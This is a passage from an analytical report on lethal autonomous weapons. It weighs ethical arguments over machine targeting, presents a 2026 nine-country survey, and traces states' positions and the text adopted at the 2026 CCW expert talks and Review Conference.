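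A commander who releases an autonomous weapon also understands the act, so that last point does not distinguish the two cases. They do differ in breadth, but only by degree, and this difference supports limits on what a weapon may search for more clearly than it supports a ban.

Schwarz and Renic are more convincing about the evidence. They call the belief that machines will act more morally than soldiers "an article of faith". Heller supports his confidence in machine recognition with one company's own claim of 94.78% accuracy. He also says another system can identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty, but that figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Even if 95% accuracy held on a battlefield, and the other 5% were false alarms, a weapon that examined 200 civilians would mistake 10 of them for fighters.

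That is a good reason to doubt that the imagined weapon will exist soon, but it is not an objection to using the weapon if it did exist. Heller ended the exchange with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), whose title repeats his original charge.

### The freedom not to fire

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, both international lawyers, grant Heller's most important premise, that a machine may obey the law of war better than people do, but they still object to using such a machine. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can always hold fire out of pity, doubt or whim.

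Their main example comes from George Orwell. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, he saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". An autonomous weapon that correctly classified the man as an enemy soldier would have fired. The philosopher Michael Walzer later collected Orwell's story and others like it.

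Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that soldiers who can refuse to kill keep some of their humanity, and that the people they aim at can hope to be spared. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who says machines lack "the ability to do otherwise". They also conclude that if machines attack every lawful target they find, a war in which each strike is legal could become much deadlier than one fought by people who sometimes hold back.

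Shany and Shereshevsky use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person can intervene during the attack itself. They therefore see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support software, whose users can still say no. In practice, that freedom may be slight. Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that an operator using Project Maven, the American targeting programme, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. At 45 seconds per target, the operator can refuse but is unlikely to notice details about a person that might make her hold fire.

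Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that greatly reduced suffering might be justified, since their argument only raises the standard such a weapon has to meet. They also concede that engineers might build a weapon that held fire where people often do, which would weaken the argument from the law's permissive structure, but they see few signs that states plan to build one.

A simpler version of the second idea already seems possible. A commander can give a weapon a narrower target profile than the law allows, for example by limiting it to soldiers who are operating a mortar. The commander can still show restraint this way, but has to decide before the launch, when nobody can see the man on the parapet. The army loses unplanned mercy, though a few memorable stories are not enough to establish how common such mercy is.

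Soldiers also depart from the plan by killing people they should spare, such as prisoners. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they value choice itself, not just compassion. But if choice matters regardless of how soldiers use it, it does little for the person being targeted. Their argument is stronger if it rests on how often soldiers spare people.

The argument from mercy also applies only indirectly to the farmer on his tractor. He was never a lawful target, so he needed to be recognized as a civilian rather than shown mercy. Mercy could protect him if he were working beside a real tank, because proportionality might then permit a strike that also killed him, and a pilot who saw him could still decide to wait.

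### If the weapon would save civilians

Over 1,000 attacks, the imagined weapon would hit civilians 10 times and soldiers would hit them 30 times. An army that refuses the weapon to protect dignity accepts 20 more attacks that hit civilians, who have not agreed to die so that someone who understands death can kill the enemy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the view that using such weapons would be a moral obligation. Heller likewise criticizes objections of principle because they would forbid autonomous weapons even if the weapons reduced civilian casualties.

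This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, and appealing to dignity does not answer it. Civilians have dignity too, and respecting them surely includes using the most effective means available to avoid killing them. If the figures were reliable and the army had no other way to match them, refusing the weapon would be very hard to justify to the people it would have saved.

Shany and Shereshevsky's point complicates the calculation. Suppose that for every 1,000 attacks soldiers carry out, they hold fire another 50 times out of mercy, and that the weapon never does. Choosing the weapon then means about 20 fewer attacks on civilians and 50 more on enemy soldiers. Most people would probably still put the civilians first, but there is now a moral objection to either choice.

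The ICRC replies that claims of lower risk to civilians remain contentious without supporting evidence and depend heavily on context. Precision does not help if an army has the wrong information about its target. Advocates also argue that armies have a duty to protect their own soldiers. The ICRC finds this unconvincing as an argument for autonomy because remote control also keeps soldiers out of danger. It makes a possible exception for defense against incoming missiles, which people may be too slow to stop.

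An army could also put the same sensors and software into a weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack. If that version spared just as many civilians, the army could have the benefit without giving up human choice. Sparing civilians conflicts with human choice only where requiring approval makes the results worse, because the person is too slow, the enemy jams the link, or the person misreads correct data, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Advocates of autonomous weapons therefore have to show that they do better than supervised ones, not just better than unaided soldiers.

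### Easier resort to force

A safer weapon can still kill more civilians if an army uses it more often. At the rates above, 100 attacks by soldiers would hit civilians 3 times, and 400 attacks by the weapon would hit them 4 times. Critics expect armies to use the weapon more often because governments lose political support when their own soldiers die, and using machines would reduce those deaths.

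*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of troops. Few governments have ever had that choice, so such findings are better evidence of what people might do than of what governments have done. Older technology provides a partial precedent. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need approval from Congress to continue its air operations in Libya, partly because no American ground troops were involved and the risk of American casualties was low. The low risk to soldiers helped the administration avoid a legal check on continuing the intervention, though it did not cause the intervention itself.

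Crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones already produced this effect. Autonomous weapons could increase it, because a small team could release many of them without needing a pilot for each. The ICRC is also concerned that growing physical and psychological distance from the battlefield may make violence easier or less controlled. But fear of casualties also discourages governments from intervening to stop massacres. Making force easier to use is worse only if governments would mostly use it badly, a reasonable concern that depends on the government.

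### Biased recognition of people

A weapon that targets people has to identify fighters by signs such as clothing, posture, behaviour or an object in the hand. The ICRC doubts that engineers could write a workable profile for "enemy combatant", because a fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is immediately protected from attack. A shepherd with a rifle may also be mistaken for a fighter.

Bias enters when the training data show some groups less often than others, or mainly in certain roles. Schwarz and Renic point out that developers often build and test autonomous systems on small samples, some of them synthetic. They also cite researchers who found too little data to train software to detect violent behaviour well. The same action can look different from one person to the next, and a harmless action can look violent.

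The best-known measurements come from civilian software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Each was wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. These figures show that real software can concentrate its errors on one group, like the munitions that mistook only tractors for tanks. They do not predict a weapon's errors, because a weapon need not use faces at all.

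Such a bias may be perfectly predictable, so testing for predictability does not remove the objection. Human soldiers stereotype people too, and software has the advantage that testers can measure its errors group by group and engineers can try to correct them. But every copy of the weapon carries the same bias, while a squad of soldiers may include someone who knows what local shepherds look like.

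### Police and armed groups

Heyns used a term that covers both war and law enforcement, because some of the same problems arise in both and he did not want governments to treat them only as a disarmament matter. The moral case against autonomous weapons is stronger in policing. In war, membership of the enemy's forces is usually enough to make someone a lawful target. Police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, which depends on what a particular person is doing at that moment and could not be established from a profile of a type of person.

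Autonomous weapons could spread to the police through surplus equipment, shared suppliers and officers who have used them in the army. In 2016 police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Officers controlled the robot and decided to detonate the charge, so the attack was not autonomous, but it shows how quickly a police force can turn a machine designed for another purpose into a weapon.

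Armed groups could copy software cheaply and install it on commercial drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from modified hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, again under human control. Such a group would have no weapons reviewer and little reason to keep its munitions away from civilians. An army's test records would not show how a copied weapon behaved on different hardware, and a treaty might reduce the supply of components without changing the group's intentions.

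### Effects on soldiers

Autonomous weapons could spare soldiers both danger and the experience of killing. Distance alone does not spare them that experience, since drone crews often spend hours watching the people they kill. US Air Force researchers surveyed about 1,100 drone operators and reported in 2014 that roughly 4% had symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. A commander who releases an autonomous munition and later reads a report might suffer less.

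Some of the critics Heller discusses think that killing is acceptable only if the killer suffers psychologically for it. This is an odd requirement, since nobody proposes making soldiers suffer more than they do now. A better version of the concern is that reluctance to kill restrains people. Schwarz and Renic argue from history that misconduct in war becomes more likely when systematic, anonymous processes of violence replace individual agency. Their example of the operator approving target after target fits that pattern, although she was using decision-support software rather than an autonomous weapon. It is not known whether people who only launch autonomous weapons would become more careless over a career, and the drone survey does not show this because it measured distress.

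### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from recommending evacuation routes to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people online in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region.

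The table gives average ratings for three of these uses. The last column shows agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units autonomously | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
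| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous weapon was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but only the British average fell below 4, the middle of the scale. Comparisons between countries are approximate because people may use the scale differently from one country to another.

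The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because people agreed strongly that machines must never decide on life and death alone but gave a lukewarm or mildly favourable rating to a machine that does something very similar. The wording may explain part of this. The question described a defence system that attacks "units", and some respondents may not have pictured it killing anyone. Jungherr and colleagues expect that ratings of an offensive weapon would have been more closely tied to opposition in principle.

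With other factors held constant, people in the same study whose opposition to lethal autonomy was one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous weapon about 0.17 points lower. People who were one standard deviation more optimistic about AI's benefits to society rated it about 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses combined, that opposition made almost no difference. Opinions about military AI seem to depend more on what people think of AI in general than on moral arguments about killing.

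The share of respondents who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Those with stronger objections in principle were more likely to leave all six unrated, so the averages in the table may overstate support.

Public opinion has some standing in this debate because of the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on war since 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be unlawful under this clause alone. In 2018 the ICRC treated opinion polls as a possible marker of the public conscience and reported general opposition to autonomous weapons. It also counted campaigns by doctors, veterans, religious figures and victims against earlier weapons.

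The newer survey makes it harder to claim that autonomous weapons, at least defensive ones, are clearly contrary to the public conscience. Its results indicate that a rule requiring human control would probably be popular and that a ban on military AI in general would not. They cannot show whether the dignity argument is sound, since a majority can be wrong about what people owe one another. The researchers also did not ask about a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and they did not survey people in Ukraine or any other active conflict zone, where people are most likely to encounter these weapons.

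## What states and organisations want, and what the talks have agreed

Governments at the Geneva talks mostly agree that people should control weapons. Russia opposes new rules, but its delegate told a September 2026 meeting, held to prepare the November review of the convention, that human control is an important part of complying with the law of war. Governments disagree about whether an international text should specify what that control consists of, and whether the text should be legally binding. Delegations set out their positions at the September meeting, and the United Nations has published an automatic transcript of it.

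### The case for binding rules

The ICRC wants a treaty because it thinks restating the law of war gives too little direction to the people who build and use these weapons. In its August 2026 working paper, it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. In support of the ban, the ICRC cites the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and the risk that police forces and armed groups would use such weapons too.

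This ban would not have protected the farmer, because the munitions' target profile described tanks, not people. The ICRC's other proposed prohibition, on unpredictable autonomous weapons, is more relevant to his case. The ICRC told the September meeting that this second prohibition had found broad support throughout the talks.

Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The coalition considers control central largely because it thinks nobody can be responsible without it. In its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in March 2026, it supported a paragraph asking states to provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training, arguing that users can control only what they understand. Human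 Rights Watch makes a similar case and adds ethical and security concerns.

Austria's main argument is about legal clarity. Its delegate warned that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way, and the law will become weaker. Brazil wants a new binding protocol to the convention. At the expert group's last session, it read out a joint statement for 47 states, coordinated with Norway and Ireland, and Algeria made a similar statement for the African parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, and four more had joined them by early September.

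Singapore raised the most practical objection to moving quickly. It also hopes for binding rules, but thinks a premature treaty would achieve little if the states best able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. Supporters of a treaty have to show either that those states will join or that the treaty would restrain them anyway. The 1997 mine ban treaty gives some hope of restraint because its norm has influenced a few governments that never signed, though armed forces can give up mines more easily than a weapon they expect an enemy to have.

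### The case against new rules

Russia would let each state decide what form human control takes. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, but its delegate offered no evidence for this.

If each state decides what counts as control, a government could decide that ordering the launch of the tractor munitions was enough. Other governments could not then show that this government had broken a common standard on control, because no such standard would exist. It could still have broken the rules on verifying targets.

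The United States agrees that existing law suffices, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American delegations have also opposed any fixed formula for control, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They prefer the Pentagon's flexible standard of appropriate human judgement.

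In September the American delegate asked for more time and for further work on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. The United States proposed a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Much of this would help negotiators write a treaty, but it would also let them delay doing so.

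Israel's delegate said little beyond praising the convention as the right place for the discussion and stressing that the group's results do not predetermine their legal status. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding commitments in November.

Turkey gave the most precise account of the limits of its agreement. A few hours before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said, according to the UN's automatic transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require a person to control a weapon directly and constantly. It said a weapon may perform functions such as navigation and self-protection by itself, within limits that a person has authorised. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it added that it would review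 new weapons only as far as its own obligations require.

On that reading, the attack on the tractor could comply with everything the group wrote about control, provided it complied with existing law. Other governments can reject the reading, but a text adopted by consensus is weak evidence of a shared obligation if one participant has stated on the record that the text creates no obligations.

Lawyers disagree about how much a user must verify before activating a weapon. Relying on existing law would also leave that disagreement unresolved, as would a treaty that did not settle the question in fairly specific terms.

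### China, India and the United Kingdom

None of these three governments asked the September meeting for treaty negotiations, and none ruled them out.

China gave the shortest statement. It supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but left open whether the rules should be binding.

India was much closer to the opponents. It wanted the group to continue deliberating, with enough time to keep pace with the technology, and to discuss how governments apply the agreed elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and pointed out that states face different security situations. This is a serious consideration for a government with two nuclear-armed neighbours, but almost any state could use the same argument against almost any limit.

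The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that builds on the group's results, has broad support and draws on legal, military and technical expertise. It did not say whether the eventual instrument should be binding.

France and Switzerland took positions between the camps. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for less. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument and was willing to combine it with non-binding political commitments.

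### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI developers have set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. At about the same time, OpenAI reached an agreement that bars the Pentagon from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore change the limit by changing its policy. A year earlier, Google had dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

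Terms like these cover only the company's own products, so no AI developer's terms applied if the manufacturer of the tractor munitions wrote its own recognition software.

### From "interaction" to "control"

In 2019 the expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. They confirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. They refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. They also mention a responsible chain of human command and control, but do not require a person to control the use of force.

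The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS repeated much of the 2019 language on accountability and went further on control. Under the draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons are lawful. The draft then lists measures, but only as things that states "should" do.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegations in 2025 whether this phrase covers indirect control, such as control exercised before the weapon selects its target. The group's answer seems to be yes, since Italy described the control in the final report as either direct or indirect. The commander in the tractor case exercised indirect control when she chose the area and the two hours. This would not be sufficient under accounts of meaningful human control that require a judgement about each target.

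The word order also changed in September 2026, when the draft's "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement". Because "human" now describes only "judgement", a reader could take the control to be automatic. Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece's delegate preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another UN transcript. That clarification probably removes the ambiguity, though the new phrase is harder to quote on its own without misleading readers.

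### The December draft and the final report

The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In the final week it discussed a revised draft report, which UNODA dates to 3 September, the day before the session was due to end. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

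The table compares the December draft with the final report as the chair, delegations, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Context-appropriate human judgement and control needed for compliance with international law | Control and human judgement needed for compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |
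| Practical measures | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; timely deactivation | Some basic measures, but not the specific operational guidance the ICRC wanted |
| Changes to the mission | The system should not significantly change its own mission settings without human intervention | No such limit, according to France and Norway |
| Effects nobody can foresee | No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | Weaker wording; Brazil found no clear prohibition |
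| Understanding the weapon | Tests, realistic simulations and training, so that users know its capabilities and limits | People must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures must be taken into account | References removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Review after a modification | States should review significant changes | Left out |
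| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | None of these words | None of these words |
| Responsibility | Stays with people and states, not machines | Kept |
| Accountability | States must ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations | Measures on both responsibility and accountability, but too weak for Mexico and lacking practical detail for France |

The limit on changes to the mission seems to have stayed in the text until very late in the talks. Human Rights Watch asked delegates on 1 September to keep a requirement that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission settings, and Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the last afternoon. The tractor munitions would have met this requirement, because they kept to the area, time and target type that the operator had entered. The requirement would matter much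 more for a weapon that learned during its mission and widened its own search.

The final report also dropped an ethics clause and narrowed the reference to international law. It kept some wording on bias, which Norway counted among the gains.

### Predictability and the other deleted terms

Human Rights Watch, Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba regretted that some or all of the terms "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" were missing from the final report. Brazil's delegate said that all earlier versions of the rolling text had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability, but the December 2025 draft contains none of these words.

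The four words appeared in the drafts of mid-2026. Ireland pointed to the chair's version of 5 June, and the ICRC's August paper describes a paragraph in the July draft that covered all four. It would have required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The final report therefore lost a great deal compared with July, but nothing on these four words compared with December.

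According to a UN transcript of the September debate, one delegate said the wording was difficult because the terms have separate technical meanings. The delegation wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. This is a sensible standard, since it requires engineers to tell a commander enough to decide whether to launch, but not to explain every output of a neural network.

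Part of this idea remains in the final report. If people must be able to understand what effects the weapon is likely to have in different circumstances, they need some ability to predict its behaviour. In the tractor case, that would be a good reason to tell the commander about the false matches. The requirement does much less to ensure reliability, since a commander can understand that a weapon often fails. It does nothing to ensure traceability, because an army could meet it before the launch and still be unable to work out afterwards which version of the profile the weapon was using when it killed the farmer.

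The weaker wording on unforeseeable effects may be the greater loss. The December draft prohibited people from using an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. A court could check whether they had met that requirement, but nobody has worked out how to measure "predictability" on its own. Deleting the clause still doesn't make such attacks lawful. Panama reminded the September meeting that the elements are not binding and cannot be interpreted as conflicting with existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

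The duties in the final report largely repeat existing law, and Turkey joined consensus on the understanding that all of them do. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, concludes that the report as a whole does little more than that. But the group also agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which the American delegate said had long eluded it, and on the need for control as well as judgement. It had agreed on neither in 2019. The definition covers the tractor munitions, which makes it harder for a government to avoid future rules by calling its weapon something else.

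### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the convention's parties endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The parties met for the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, and the proposal failed. Russia's objections about procedure had led to several formal meetings being cancelled earlier in the week, The News reported.

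The parties reached a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a binding protocol is possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

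The new mandate goes further than the old one, since the group is now to develop the instrument itself. Until 2026 it was to formulate elements that an instrument might contain. Before the conference, Ireland, New Zealand and several others had rejected a simple extension of the old mandate, and Austria had warned that another round of deliberation would not settle the questions left open in September. Whether the next two years become another such round depends on whether the opponents negotiate over text or keep asking for more discussion.

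Those opponents have also kept their veto, and a government that accepts the draft in 2028 can still refuse to make it binding. Because the legal form will be decided last, delegations will have to write the rules without knowing whether they will be binding. Some may accept stricter wording if they expect it to be voluntary. Others, like Turkey in September, will probably try to weaken every sentence in case it becomes law.

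Article 8 of the convention also allows a majority of parties to call a conference on an additional protocol, and Panama suggested in September that delegations explore this route. The 70 parties that supported negotiations by then could probably call one, but it would presumably also work by consensus, so the same few states could stop it from adopting anything.

### Votes in the General Assembly

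The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The second resolution set up talks among all UN members in New York. They lasted only two days, after states that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva pushed for a limit, according to Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*.

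In 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia. The committee's 2026 resolution received 163 votes in favour, and the ICRC interprets it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

The UN has 193 members, so at most 30 did not vote for the 2026 resolution. Nearly all parties to the convention are UN members, which means that more than 90 of the 128 must have voted for it, at least 20 more than had supported negotiations on the expert group's text in September. Some governments may have changed their minds. Others may find it easier to vote for a non-binding resolution than to commit themselves in a forum that could produce a treaty.

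The Assembly could also start its own treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. No state that possesses nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and Singapore fears the same outcome for autonomous weapons. Russia and India told the September meeting that they opposed moving the subject to another forum or creating parallel rules. South Africa, which wants negotiations to begin, also advised against leaving the convention, because it thinks dividing the work between several forums would deepen the disagreements.

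## Whether the legal framing sidelines ethical and social questions

Delegates in Geneva have mostly asked whether armies can use autonomous weapons in compliance with the law of war, and whether users can foresee the weapons' effects. Some critics think that this focus settles in advance which objections count. The fear that a weapon will attack civilians is relevant to compliance, but the objection that no machine should select people to kill, however accurately, is not. Nor is the concern that governments will go to war more readily when machines do the fighting, because a government can start a needless war with lawful weapons.

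Critics argue that the legal framing sidelines ethical and social objections to autonomous weapons. The limited discussion of ethics in the texts from the Geneva talks does not prove this, since powerful states might have blocked moral limits under any framing. The critics are right only if these objections would have made more progress had delegates been discussing a different question.

### Dignity before distinction

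In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer, who both want a ban, made this criticism of others on their own side. They thought campaigners relied too heavily on the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate, and traced this to two earlier campaigns. Activists won the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines by presenting mines as weapons that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions by comparing unexploded bomblets to mines. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, its main question was whether they were inherently indiscriminate.

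This argument would fail if engineers built weapons able to distinguish civilians from soldiers, which Rosert and Sauer considered unlikely but possible. Opponents of a ban already cited that possibility, which drew campaigners into speculative disputes about future software. The argument could also lead to restrictions rather than a ban, such as confining the weapons to the high seas or other places with few civilians.

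Rosert and Sauer also object on moral grounds to making danger to civilians the main reason for a ban. A weapon that kills only soldiers would then seem acceptable, and they reject that conclusion because soldiers have dignity too. They would therefore put dignity first, and argue that only people should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

Calling a weapon indiscriminate does not logically imply that an accurate one would be acceptable, but relying on that objection alone is politically risky. A government that had joined a ban only to protect civilians would have no stated reason to keep it once the weapons became accurate. Campaigners can avoid this problem and still argue for protecting civilians. The ICRC, for example, proposes both a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on where armies may use the others.

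Rosert and Sauer also argue that if no soldier has to bear responsibility for killing, the society that sends the machines may stop concerning itself with the killing and lose touch with humanitarian norms. A test of legal compliance would not detect this effect, and they offer no measurements of it.

They expected appeals to dignity to win public support because most people react to these weapons viscerally rather than as lawyers. They cited polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. The nine-country survey from 2026 gives less reason for optimism, since moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no effect on how people rated military AI in general.

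The campaign's history also complicates the causal claim. Human Rights Watch was asking its legal question three years before the Geneva meetings began, so campaigners brought the legal framing to the convention rather than adopting it there. They used it because it had worked twice before, though a forum devoted to the law of war gave them good reason to keep it.

### Law that a computer could apply

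Legal scholars have criticised the framing too. In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) complains that most of his colleagues ask only whether new weapons are compatible with existing rules. The title refers to how armies seek to rise above both their enemies and themselves through technology. They want to be out of their enemies' physical reach and morally superior to them, and to replace fallible human judgement with something more rational.

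Kalpouzos thinks lawyers contribute to the second kind of distance when they treat a legal rule as something software could in principle apply. If a program can work out whether an attack is proportionate, the law no longer seems to require a person who makes that judgment and can be blamed for getting it wrong.

Kalpouzos wants an "irreducible" law of war, one that depends on the judgement of a person in a particular situation, including her emotions and imagination. In the tractor case, a lawyer concerned with compatibility would ask whether the target profile separated tanks from tractors well enough. Kalpouzos would also ask who decided to use violence on that farmland, and what she understood about the people living there. He does not conclude that ethics should replace law. He also doubts that a ban would succeed, and suspects that it would miss the real problem.

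A weapons reviewer would struggle to apply this idea, and Kalpouzos presents it as a beginning. But part of it can fit into an ordinary legal text. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a human assesses legal obligations, particularly those concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Such a rule would use law to keep judgement with people. If Kalpouzos is right, the problem is a narrow idea of what law is, and arguing less about law would not solve it.

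### The mandate and the drafts

The expert group's 2023 mandate, reprinted in the CCW's *Final report* (2025), called for "expertise on legal, military and technological aspects" but did not mention ethics or the social sciences. It did not exclude other experts, however. The ethicist Wendell Wallach had addressed delegates in 2016, and the Holy See takes part in the talks as a party to the convention. In 2018 the group wrote that "ethical perspectives" should guide its work, although Rosert and Sauer point out that five of the ten principles it proposed that year were legal and none mentioned human dignity. The mandate is therefore only weak evidence that anyone excluded ethics, and better evidence of what governments thought they needed to know.

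The December draft uses the word "ethical" once, in a provision calling on states to ensure that autonomous weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, which includes a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair told observers in January that one of his aims in revising this part of the text was to separate legal from ethical obligations.

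The same draft linked human judgement and control to compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". The broader term "international law" left room for human rights law, which governs policing as well as war. Rosert and Sauer consider human rights law the branch of law best suited to the dignity argument, though still secondary to morality.

Both passages, or close equivalents, lasted into the final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged delegates to keep an ethics reference in paragraph 36 and welcomed the wider reference to international law in paragraph 35. Four days later, Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text had dropped the ethics reference and replaced the wider reference to international law with one to international humanitarian law alone. The group did not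 publish the text immediately, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, so the first accounts came from people who had followed the talks.

The narrowing may be less complete than that account suggests. On 3 September the chair announced that he had aligned one paragraph with the convention's preamble, according to the UN's automatic transcript. It was probably the paragraph containing the wider reference, since he had just deleted the one before it and renumbered the rest. In March, Belgium's delegate had said the preamble refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to another UN transcript. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that human rights law continues to apply in wartime. If the final report uses the preamble's phrase, lawyers can still argue that human rights law applies during a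 war, but the phrase would not cover ordinary policing.

Keeping the ethics clause would have done little for the farmer on the tractor. The commander could have given ethics due regard and launched anyway, and no court could have checked. The clause also did not answer the dignity objection, which opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people. It only asked people to consider ethics while using them.

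A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have answered the ethical objection. On 31 August the Holy See and Sri Lanka asked for one, Sri Lanka to prevent "digital dehumanization", according to the UN's automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch wanted the same ban but told delegates the next day that it could wait for treaty negotiations. This was a reasonable tactic because other provisions were at risk that week, but it meant that a leading campaign group had ranked the moral demand below keeping the existing draft.

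### Who asked for the changes

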